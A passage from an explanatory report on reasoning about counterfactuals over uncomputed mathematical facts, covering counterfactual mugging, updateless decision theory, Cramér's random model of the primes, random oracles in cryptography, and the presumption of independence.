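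It is also hard to predict when a fact will be computed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

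## Using the probabilities of an earlier stage of computation

A reasoner can keep its answer to a counterfactual from changing by using the probabilities it held before it computed the fact. At stage n, it works out P_m(Y = y | do(X = x)), where m is an earlier stage. A number theorist could do this today by supposing the Riemann hypothesis false and reasoning as in 2025, when the supposition cast no doubt on proof checkers. Further computing can't change the answer, because stage m is over. But the reasoner has to choose m, and may discard good information by going back.

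### Paying for a digit of pi

The usual argument for going back involves a bet. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem of counterfactual mugging in March 2009 with a tossed coin, and in September he replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly, approaches a player who hasn't computed a certain distant digit. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask for $100. If it is even, Omega will pay $10,000, provided that the player would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd. (Nesov's Omega asks for money on an even digit, which makes no difference to the problem.)

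Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Suppose the player then learns that the digit is odd. Paying now loses $100 and brings nothing in return, so a player who uses current probabilities will refuse. Omega can foresee this, so the same player would have received nothing for an even digit.

Surgery alone doesn't determine what the player should do. Setting the digit to even in the model shows, both before and after the computation, that a player with a policy of paying would have received $10,000. But the computation lowers the probability of the even case from one half to zero. Going back to the earlier stage restores the probability of one half. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Nesov's version of the problem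 extends this idea from what the agent observes to what it computes.

If the digit is even, Omega also has to reason counterfactually, working out what the player would have done had it been odd. Nesov imagines the player as a program and Omega as a surgeon who alters it. For example, the program might compute the digit and pay only if it is even. Running this program unchanged wouldn't tell Omega what it needs to know, because the digit is even and the program pays. So Omega replaces the test's result with "odd" and runs the altered code, which refuses to pay. The altered code contains no contradiction, since it is just a different program.

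One commenter asked what Omega would do if the bet were on whether 0 is odd. Nesov answered that a distant digit affects a program in few places, so a surgeon can find them, whereas the parity of small numbers affects it almost everywhere. The commenter concluded that neither case has an objective answer and that Omega's result depends on how Omega is built. A player who knew Omega's code could rewrite their own so that the surgery gave the answer they wanted. The commenter also described a version that avoids this problem, in which Omega works out what the player would do if told that the digit is odd, which only requires running the player's program with that message as input.

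Counterfactual mugging is contrived, but Garrabrant argues in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that problems like it are common. In his example, an agent knows a bit that a powerful predictor does not, and can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, an agent that would have taken the $5 on a 0 also gets a large reward, say $100. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1, which is worth 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $110, or $57.50 on average. An agent that uses a logical inductor and decides after seeing the bit learns to take the $10 every time, and averages $10, because it can't get the reward on a 0 and its choice on a 1 doesn't affect what it would have done on a 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to accepting a small social disadvantage in order to act the same way whether or not one has a secret.

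### A prior for mathematics

The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers a version of Nesov's problem in which an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program to face Omega on its behalf. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit, and the AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. This is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other. An AI that accepts bets on digits of pi should therefore write a program that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. The post concludes that to be consistent with its own earlier wishes, an AI would need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises when making such decisions.

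Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* questioned whether the problem was well defined. One objection was that a player who checks the digit can't find it odd when it is even, so there is no fact about what they would do after finding it odd. One commenter proposed that Omega compare two proofs, one from "the digit is odd" to "the player pays" and one from the same premise to "the player refuses", and believe whichever is shorter. But if the digit's parity has a very short proof, the player may be unable to supply a shorter one. The commenter suggested that this might be the right result, since nobody would have agreed beforehand to a bet on whether 1 = 1.

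Another reply asked how Omega had picked the digit. If Omega looked it up before offering the game, one half may be the wrong probability even for a player who can't compute it. Omega could remove this doubt by tossing a coin to decide whether odd or even costs the player $100. The player should then pay however easy the digit is to compute, but only because the outcome again depends on a coin toss.

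The 2012 post grew out of a question that Wei Dai had raised about a week earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Two parties building an AI together could agree now on how much weight it will give to each side's interests, although facts they haven't worked out may later make those weights look wrong. Or they could let the AI set the weights when it knows more. In choosing between these options, they also choose which stage of computation's probabilities to use.

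At a 2013 workshop, researchers tried to construct a logical prior. They wanted an agent that would pay Omega but would still compute the digit if someone offered an ordinary bet on it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes three attempts:

- Start with an empty theory and add axioms one at a time, checking only that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may both produce a short contradiction.
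- Score each theory by how many consistency checks it passes, and say that A implies B if the best theory containing A also contains B. With this rule, A can imply both a statement and its negation.
- Give weight to several theories, such as one in which the billionth digit of pi is even and one in which it is odd. Draw random proofs from them, with the probability of a proof depending on its length, and use the results to estimate what each choice leads to.

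The third attempt worked for the workshop's problem once the agent chose a program to run instead of an action. It can then choose a program that computes the digit before accepting an ordinary bet, and that pays Omega whatever the digit is. But the agent needs "a suitable prior" over the theories, so somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the false theory.

### Why universal inductors already know pi

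A logical inductor, the market in logical sentences, doesn't obviously have a prior to return to. Its prices change as theorems appear and as traders gain and lose money, and not all of these changes come from conditioning on new evidence. Garrabrant hoped to avoid this problem with a universal inductor, which sees no theorems. As he explains in *Universal Inductors*, a reasoner conditions on the theorems afterwards. The reasoner should then be able to remove them and return to ignorance about mathematics.

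The plan fails because a universal inductor can learn to predict the digits of pi without knowing the axioms. Universal inductors give more probability to patterns with short descriptions, and a short program prints the whole binary expansion of pi. In the limit, the inductor therefore gives that infinite sequence some positive probability c. Let p_n be the probability of its first n digits. Given those digits, the probability that all the rest are also pi's is c/p_n. As n grows, the digits rule out more of the sequences that differ from pi, so p_n falls towards c and the ratio approaches 1. If c is one in a million and p_n is 1.01 in a million, the inductor already assigns about 99 per cent probability to all the later digits being pi's.

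A sequence that matches pi for a quadrillion digits and then differs in one digit has a longer description than pi, because the description must include the position of the change. So the inductor gives little weight to the case Omega asks about, in which the digit came out differently. Universal inductors can represent doubt about which axioms are true, but a player facing Omega accepts the axioms and just hasn't finished a calculation.

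### Handing over to a later self

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a more general reason for the difficulty. An agent that only makes observations is as good at reasoning on its first day as it will ever be, so it can write a table of what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the table without thinking. An agent that computes can't do this, because its later selves will know mathematics that it doesn't. It has to hand control to a complicated program whose behaviour it can't foresee, and make sure that the program still serves its purposes. Garrabrant groups this with the problem people face when they direct an AI more capable than themselves.

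Going back to an earlier stage's probabilities may still be possible, but the argument shows that the reasoner at that stage has to do more than supply a number like one half. It also has to judge what it will later do with better information, which it still understands poorly.

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) tried to avoid the early stage altogether by asking what an agent would have earned had it followed another strategy. That requires a trustworthy account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody had. Later the same year he proposed a cruder method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which accepts the handover and makes it as simple as possible. To make its decision at stage n, the agent goes through three steps:

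1. It runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses those early prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. A policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the resulting prices to the policy it has chosen.

The agent keeps what it learns between the two stages, but it uses the early prices to choose a policy for acting on that knowledge. If the early prices can't predict the digit, it chooses a policy of paying Omega. For an ordinary bet on the same digit, it chooses a policy of reading the later price and betting on the right answer.

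The agent also occasionally tries out policies at times that can't be predicted from the early prices. It therefore learns what each policy is worth, and doesn't keep taking the $5 because of an untested belief about the $10. The list of policies has to grow slowly because the traders need time to correct overestimates. With too many candidates, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one that the market had overrated.

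Policy selection gives good answers to several other problems. In one, a predictor runs for less time than the agent, so the agent can calculate the forecast and is tempted to take both boxes. At a stage too early for that calculation, the agent can see only that a policy of taking one box makes a full box likely, so it chooses that policy. Another problem resembles Drescher's transparent boxes. A predictor sends a letter demanding money exactly when either a rare disaster has struck or the agent would pay, but not both. After reading the letter, someone may think that paying will mean there was no disaster. At the early stage, the disaster has the same probability under either policy, so the agent chooses not to pay.

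### Too early or too late

This depends on f. Suppose the agent meets Omega at stage 1,000,000, and the inductor learns at stage 5,000 that the digit is odd. Suppose also that a few rich traders dominate the market until stage 200 or so, and at stage 50 they happen to push the probability of an odd digit close to 1. Paying is worthwhile if that probability is below 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

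| Stage used to choose the policy | Probability of an odd digit | Expected value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| 10,000 | 100% | −$100 | Refuse |

If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent uses stage 1,000 and pays. But the method gives no reason to choose the square root over another function. A slower-growing f covers digits that are easier to compute, but it makes the agent use less reliable beliefs. Demski called his proposal "a dirty trick" for this reason. His results describe only what eventually happens as n grows.

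One commenter suggested adding a stage, so that an even earlier inductor would decide how the early one chooses a policy. Martín Soto replied in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also leave more decisions to an inductor with very little information. In his view, no general rule can find the right stage, because working out which information to ignore would already require considering it.

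In one problem, even a well-chosen f doesn't help. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its experiments, and otherwise lets the agent pass. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stays off the bridge. A slower f delays the proof, but as long as f keeps growing, the early stage will eventually include it. Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail, and one commenter doubted that it worked.

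Someone outside a decision problem can evaluate counterfactuals by substituting one choice for another and seeing how the payoff changes. Demski also concluded that the agent inside can only approximate this, by going back to a stage at which it didn't know its choice. Each stage gives a different account of what depends on the choice, and Demski thought that none was the correct one, although some are more sensible than others.

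### What Omega holds fixed

Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, doubted in *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) that an agent should want to be fully updateless about mathematics. Suppose Omega pays $2 if the digit has one value, provided that the agent would pay $1 when asked if it had the other. The agent is a universal inductor advanced enough to know the digit. If the digit has the value that brings the $2, a policy of paying costs the agent almost nothing, because it is nearly certain that Omega won't ask, so it adopts the policy and collects the $2. If the digit has the other value, the agent refuses to pay.

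Diffractor disputed the obvious reply that if the digit had been different, the agent's calculation of it would have been different too. An inductor, Diffractor argued, has no single calculation for Omega to alter. Some of its traders compute pi by familiar methods, some by random sampling, some in encrypted form, and some check their own work and report an error if anyone interferes. To make them all agree on a false digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If Omega changes only the calculations that are easy to find, the payoff depends on how the agent computes the digit. Suppose the true digit is the one for which Omega gives the reward. An inductor with well-hidden calculations still believes in the true digit inside Omega's scenario, so it agrees to pay there and gets the reward, while an inductor with ordinary calculations believes in the false digit, refuses,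 and gets nothing. Diffractor considered this unfair because Omega rewards the agent's way of thinking rather than its choice.

Diffractor also showed that an agent should often use more information than a strict updateless rule allows. Suppose an auxiliary bit matches the bit in Omega's bet with probability 3/4. A player who ignores it and always pays earns an average of 50 cents (1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1). A player who looks at it first should pay only if it is 1. This earns an average of $1.25 (3/4 × $2 − 1/4 × $1) when the auxiliary bit is 1 and nothing when it is 0, or 62.5 cents overall. But this works only if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit the same when imagining the other outcome. If Omega changes it too, the player should choose a policy before looking.

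Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, make the same point with a biased coin. Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration, then once more for the bet. On heads, Omega asks the player for $10. On tails, Omega gives the player $100 if the player would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the player would do after seeing the same demonstration, the player should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every demonstration the player might have seen, the player should ignore the tosses and treat the coin as fair.

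This gives a modeller a partial rule for choosing a stage. A reasoner should use everything it has computed that the counterfactual leaves unchanged, and return to earlier probabilities only for what the counterfactual changes. But to apply the rule, the modeller must decide what stays fixed, which was the difficulty with the three bits and the kind of decision that using an early stage was supposed to make easier.

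Demski and colleagues want a computing agent to behave this way, and they explain why that is hard to arrange. An inductor's initial beliefs are, in their word, "terrible", because it hasn't yet had time to compute much. It also isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by computing. They propose using the agent's entire list of beliefs. But at any stage an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. The early stage therefore has no probabilities for what the inductor might believe later. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended the prices to these long sentences so that each change of belief becomes ordinary conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this construction, with some further conditions, will support an updateless agent, but they describe a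 version that Demski and Soto built in 2023 as not very good.

### How long to stay at an early stage

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers whether an agent should use the same early stage forever. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same odd digit. If the digit had been even, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The amounts are the same each time, so an agent that keeps its original probabilities pays every week. After two years it has spent $10,400 for the sake of a case that is mathematically impossible.

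Demski suggests that an agent might use an early stage but keep moving it forward, so that it eventually uses every fact it learns. Under the square-root rule, an agent that computes a digit at stage 5,000 would stop paying at stage 25,000,000. He doesn't insist that rationality requires this, but he worries that an agent with broad initial beliefs will otherwise act on strange possibilities forever. For example, if it once gave a 50 per cent chance to living among lizards who richly reward anyone who refuses Omega, it might keep refusing on Earth to please them.

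Cole Wyeth has the same worry about mathematics in particular. He writes in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that an agent that is updateless about logic could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. He prefers an agent that makes commitments using everything it knows now. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), he advises anyone who wants to be updateless to start from "some reasonably recent set of beliefs". Such an agent would pay Omega for digits it computes later, but not for those it already knows. This is a sensible compromise for decisions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have followed from a claim they have already refuted.

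In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that the trade-off between learning and commitment is fundamental and also arises between agents. In the game of Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive if the other gives way, but both suffer badly if neither does. A player who learns that the opponent is determined to be aggressive will give way. Each player may therefore want to commit to being aggressive before thinking about the other, and if both do this, both suffer badly.

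Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but replied that the earlier self must still decide which actions may depend on which information. Agents with different initial beliefs will decide this differently, and no rule independent of those beliefs can settle it.

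One participant in the discussion was put off by these difficulties and proposed ignoring observations but always using the results of computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it will refuse Omega's bet once it has computed the digit. Hebbar's 2026 version of functional decision theory makes a similar distinction. Soto doubted that computing and observing can be sharply distinguished, and pointed out that other agents might gain by ignoring the distinction. The participant accepted the loss, reasoning that bets like Omega's are probably rare.

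### The stage as a modelling choice

A modeller who goes back to an earlier stage of computation chooses a graph as well as a probability. The traveller with the calculators drew two graphs in turn before working out the product, and the two graphs give different answers about what the third screen would have shown. Since the traveller didn't know the product when drawing either graph, going back to a stage before it was known doesn't settle which graph to use.

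If the traveller forgot only the product, the last digits would reveal it again, and so would casting out elevens, the value of 678 × 13, or the result of 339 × 1,974. To be ignorant of the product, the traveller has to forget all of these too, and finding them requires judging which facts depend on which. Going back to a definite date avoids that judgement but also discards unrelated results that the traveller may need.

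A modeller therefore has to choose and report the stage, along with the roots and the background terms. The choice does not always matter. In the example with Omega, every stage from about 200 to 5,000 gives the same advice, and a modeller can check this by repeating the calculation at several of them. The choice matters more when a conditional probability never converges, as with the one that alternated between odd and even stages, because neighbouring stages then give nearly opposite answers.

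## Checking the independence assumption: prime numbers and hash functions

Every model so far has treated its roots as independent. The traveller who gave 339 × 1,974 its own root assumed independence by oversight, and nothing in the model showed the mistake. Number theorists have long made a similar assumption about prime numbers, and cryptographers have made one about hash functions. Both fields have proofs that the assumption sometimes leads to false conclusions, and these proofs show what a modeller should look for.

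### Cramér's random primes

Chance plays no part in whether a whole number is prime, but in 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as if it did. In his model, each number n from 3 upwards is prime with probability 1/ln n (ln is the natural logarithm), independently of every other number. Near a million, this probability is about 7 per cent. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) traces the formula to Gauss, who examined the primes up to 3 million and noticed that their density near n is about 1/ln n.

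The model predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, with a standard deviation of about 270. The true number is 78,498, about half a standard deviation lower. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that the model also gives the right density of primes in intervals that start at a large number X and are slightly longer than √X, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved.

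The model is less reliable at predicting how much the count varies from one interval to the next. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals* (a different paper with the same title), report that the variation matches Cramér's model for intervals near X that are about ln X long. For much longer intervals, they give evidence that the model predicts too much variation. At a length of √X, the true variance should be about half the model's.

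### The dependence that small primes create

Cramér's model makes an obvious mistake about neighbouring numbers. It treats n and n + 1 as independent, so it predicts thousands of pairs in which both are prime. But one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The model also underestimates the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2:

| Pairs below a million | Cramér's model | Corrected for small primes | Actual number |
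|---|---|---|---|
| n and n + 1 both prime | About 6,250 | 0 | 1 |
| n and n + 2 both prime | About 6,250 | About 8,250 | 8,169 |

We correct the estimate for twin primes one small prime at a time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so we multiply the estimate by 2. The probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but 1/3 for n and n + 2, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16. As we include more primes, the product settles at about 1.32. For n and n + 1, the factor for 2 is zero because one of the two numbers is always even.

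We can also repair the model itself by first removing the multiples of small primes and then giving the remaining numbers a higher probability of being prime, as *Primes in short intervals* (2020) describes. Removing the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 8 numbers in every 30. Near a million, each of these is prime with probability 27 per cent instead of 7. In a causal graph, this repair adds a node for the remainder when n is divided by 30, with arrows to n and all its neighbours. Cramér left this node out, much as the traveller's first graph left out the product that both calculators were computing.

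In 1985 Helmut Maier showed that the same kind of dependence affects much longer intervals, which start at x and have length (ln x)^A for some fixed A. When A is greater than 2, Cramér's model predicts that the number of primes divided by its expected value approaches 1 as x grows. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) contrasts this prediction with Maier's theorem, which shows that however large x becomes, some intervals contain more primes than expected by at least a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer.

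We can see the cause with the primes 2, 3 and 5. Of the seven numbers from 30k to 30k + 6, only 30k + 1 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the next seven, 30k + 7, 30k + 11 and 30k + 13 are not. The second stretch therefore has, on average, three times as many primes as the first, however large k is. Cramér's model predicts almost the same number in both.

Maier considered intervals that start just after a multiple of the product of all the primes up to about ln x. Multiples of these small primes fall at the same positions in every such interval, and the number of positions left differs slightly from the average. For intervals of length (ln x)³, the surplus is about 0.5 per cent in the limit. Near 10^100, such an interval has about 12 million numbers and 53,000 primes, and the model's standard deviation is about 0.4 per cent of the prime count, nearly as large as the surplus. Near 10^1000,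 the standard deviation is about 0.04 per cent, so a surplus of 0.5 per cent would be 12 standard deviations.

How much Maier's deviations matter depends on the question. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses a Cramér-style model to judge how well an algorithm might perform, and describes the deviations as too small to rule out the hoped-for performance. They would matter more to someone betting on the number of primes in one of Maier's intervals.

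### Hash functions as random tables

A hash function converts a message of any length into a short string, its digest. SHA-256, a widely used example, gives a digest of 256 bits. Anyone can run it, and the same message always gives the same digest, but nobody knows how to predict a digest without computing it.

The random oracle model replaces the hash function with an imaginary table containing a random digest for every message. Everyone, including an attacker, has to ask an oracle for entries in the table. According to *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020), cryptographers usually prove that a scheme is secure with the random table, then substitute a real hash function, such as SHA-3, and assume that the scheme remains secure.

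In such a proof, the prover often plays the oracle. The table is too big to write out, so the prover fills in each entry when somebody first asks for it. This lets the prover set an entry to a chosen value, provided that nobody has asked for it yet and the value looks random. Cryptographers call this programming or reprogramming the oracle.

Digital signatures based on the RSA encryption system illustrate this. The public key consists of two numbers, N and e. A valid signature on message m is a number s such that sᵉ leaves the remainder H(m), the digest of m, when divided by N. For example, if N = 33, e = 3 and H(m) = 26, then 5 is a valid signature, because 5³ = 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. With a realistic N, finding s is supposed to be infeasible without the secret key.

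The proof shows that anyone who can forge signatures can also solve this root-finding problem. The attacker expects to see some genuine signatures first, but the prover has no secret key to make them with. So the prover picks the signature first, choosing 5 at random, then calculates 26 from it and enters 26 in the table as the digest of m. For one other message, the prover enters the number whose root they want to find. If the attacker forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the root.

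Entering 26 in the table closely resembles surgery on an uncomputed fact, although this comparison is the report's own. The prover changes one entry and leaves the rest alone, as a modeller does when setting the digit D to 7. If the attacker had already asked for the digest of m, the change would be obvious, just as a reasoner who had computed D would notice a conflict. The important difference is that the table's entries are random, whereas SHA-256 already has a definite digest for every message, and a real attacker has its code.

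### Schemes that fail with every real function

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) uses this difference to prove that some signature and encryption schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure when any real function replaces the oracle.

A simplified version of their construction adds one rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a program, with m itself as the input. If the output equals H(m), the signer reveals the secret key.

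With a random table, this rule is almost harmless. The program in m has no access to the table, so its output matches a 256-bit digest with a probability of only 1 in 2²⁵⁶. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's own code as the message. The signer runs that code on m, gets exactly H(m), and reveals the key. Switching to a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can send that function's code instead. (The full construction also has to keep the signer from spending too long on slow programs.)

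The random table fails here because it treats m and H(m) as unrelated, even though m contains a copy of the function that produces H(m). Surgery that changes only one entry in the table has the same problem, because if H(m) had been different, the copy inside m should have given the different answer too. Drescher's predictor creates the same kind of link between a decision and the contents of a box by simulating the player.

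The counterexamples show that a proof in the random oracle model can't by itself guarantee that a scheme is secure, whatever function replaces the table. But they rely on a rule that gives away the secret key, which no sensible designer would include, and *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* observes that many schemes based on random oracles have been in practical use for years. The counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary schemes are insecure.

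Less contrived schemes can also fail because of a connection that their designers missed. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws and reports that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or claims. One recurring cause is that a public formula or input encoding exposes a relation that the scheme was supposed to hide. For example, if a program joins two fields without marking where the first ends, "ab" followed by "c" becomes the same input as "a" followed by "bc", so the two pairs have the same digest however good the hash function is. The other recurring cause is a mismatch between the probability distribution claimed for a scheme and the one used in its simulation or safety calculation.

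### Recent attacks on hardness assumptions

The signature proof's second assumption is that finding roots is hard without the secret key. Cryptographers suspect that problems like this are hard but have almost no proofs (benwr, 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*). AI systems tested several of these suspicions in 2026.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) puts the security of one version of HAWK at no more than 108 bits instead of the intended 128. This reduces the computation needed for an attack by a factor of at least a million, though the attack is still impractical. The AES attack covers 7 rounds, while the shortest full version has 10, and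 Aumasson sees no threat to the full cipher.

Several systems meant to resist quantum computers use mathematical grids called lattices. Some use structured lattices to save space, because a few numbers then determine the whole grid. In a result from late November, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm becomes more efficient than earlier attacks only at enormous sizes. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the relevant size in the standard systems is 256, 512 or 1,024, far below what the attack needs. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its standards. Anthropic reported no improved attacks on unstructured lattices, which lack this pattern.

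The most serious news came in December, when US agencies jointly stated that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not create an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses that had always existed "in the underlying mathematics", but did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

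RSA with sufficiently large keys remains acceptable under the same advice. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, the problem on which RSA probably depends. On this evidence, the assumption behind the signature proof still holds, at least until someone builds a large quantum computer. Valsorda's reading also concerns elliptic curves rather than hash functions, so it gives no new reason to doubt that SHA-256 digests are hard to predict. But a modeller who had treated facts about those curves as unpredictable would now need a new model, even though the curves haven't changed.

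### Presuming independence until an argument overturns it

Cramér's model and the random oracle each apply to one kind of object. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a general method. If we have estimates for two quantities X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, they propose this default:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Here E is the reasoner's estimate of a quantity's average value. For two yes-or-no facts, the default is that the probability of both being true is the product of their separate probabilities, though a later argument can overturn this. Christiano and colleagues take the principle from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao also covers the case where we have noticed one source of correlation but suspect no others. We should then treat the facts as independent once we allow for that source, as a causal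 model does with two effects of a common cause.

Heuristic estimates about primes are uncertain in two ways. Suppose we expect one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. The probabilities allow for the true number being zero or two by chance, but not for the possibility that somebody might notice a connection that changes the whole estimate. The same reasoning gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, until somebody notices that one of each pair is even. So when a modeller assigns probability 1/10 to each value of a digit, the distribution covers uncertainty about the digit but not about whether the graph is missing an arrow.

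A small circuit shows how the default can go wrong in a calculation. It takes three random bits and ends with an xor gate. If we treat all the intermediate results as independent, each of the gate's two inputs is 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64

or about 47 per cent. But the two gates feeding the xor share an input, so they usually agree. Only two of the eight possible settings of the three bits produce a 1, so the true probability is 25 per cent.

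Keeping track of how each pair of facts is related isn't always enough. Someone who knew only that the fair bits A, B and A xor B are pairwise independent might assign probability 1/8 to all three being 1, which is impossible. Christiano and colleagues regard such cases as the main difficulty in making the presumption of independence precise. They list six properties that a good general estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six.

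They also explain why improving models like Cramér's won't solve the problem. If people could prove facts about the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with those properties, they could support any conclusion by choosing which facts to prove. Logical inductors don't solve the problem either. An inductor can learn from experience that arguments like Cramér's tend to give good predictions, but it wouldn't automatically change the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture when first given such an argument for it.

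*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, extends this idea by looking for rules for estimating the outputs of circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so a reasoner that expects the next argument to raise an estimate should raise the estimate now.

More recently, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the 2022 work began, gave the example of a function that is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Suppose we want to estimate its average up to 2³⁰ and have computed 1,000 values, which sum to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other values will be similar, so it gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. If we instead presume that each unseen value averages zero and is unrelated to the others, the estimate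 is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the average of these values shrinks about as fast as it would for coin tosses. This doesn't establish that neighbouring values are independent, so ARC's researcher overstated the result by writing that independence would follow from the hypothesis.

ARC's wider aim is to find methods of this kind that estimate a computation's typical behaviour at least as accurately as sampling. It also works from a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that when an outcome is very surprising under the presumption of independence, there is some structural reason for it. If that is right, a modeller whose roots turn out to be strongly dependent can expect an explanation to exist, though it might be hard to find.

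### Testing the roots of a model

A modeller can apply these lessons before relying on a counterfactual. Suppose a club has 16 members and two prizes. For each prize, a program hashes a different sentence with SHA-256, then keeps hashing the result for a week. The last hexadecimal digit of the final digest determines the winner. Before the programs finish, the natural model treats the two final digits as independent roots and assigns a probability of 1/16 to the same member winning both prizes.

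It makes sense to look first for shared structure that is easy to find. Someone might read the program and discover, in a few minutes rather than a week, that it uses only the first word of each sentence and that both sentences begin with "The". The same member is then certain to win both prizes. Checking whether a number is even, or noticing that 339 is half of 678, also takes little work compared with the computation itself.

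The modeller should also try other factorizations, even if the probabilities look right. Suppose the club saves time by applying SHA-256 once more to the first prize's final digest and using the last digit of the result for the second prize. Nobody knows how to predict one digit from the other, so the probability of a double win is still 1/16. But different factorizations can give different answers about whether the second prize would have gone to someone else if the first digit had been a 7.

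If we change the last digit of the first digest to 7, the second winner stays the same when each digit is a root. When the whole digest is the root, the next digest should be completely different, and the second winner stays the same with probability 1/16. The first model represents a misprint in the announcement of the first winner, and the second represents a change in the computation. The modeller has to say which one the question means. Both models give the same answer about who wins the first prize.

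Another check is whether the answer stays stable with more computation. For twin primes, correcting for 2 multiplies the original estimate by 2. Including 3 changes the multiplier to 1.5, then 5 brings it to 1.41 and 7 to 1.37, so it is clearly settling down. For neighbouring primes, the correction for 2 reduces the estimate to zero. A modeller can check a counterfactual in the same way, by adding one relation at a time and repeating the surgery.

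Whether an answer is still changing does not show how accurate it is. Christiano and colleagues consider three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1, with an estimated sum of zero. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse.

The checks should also test the quantity the question is about. Maier's intervals show that many small dependences can add up in a total, even if they hardly affect any single number. If a bet depends on a thousand digests, testing them in pairs may not be enough.

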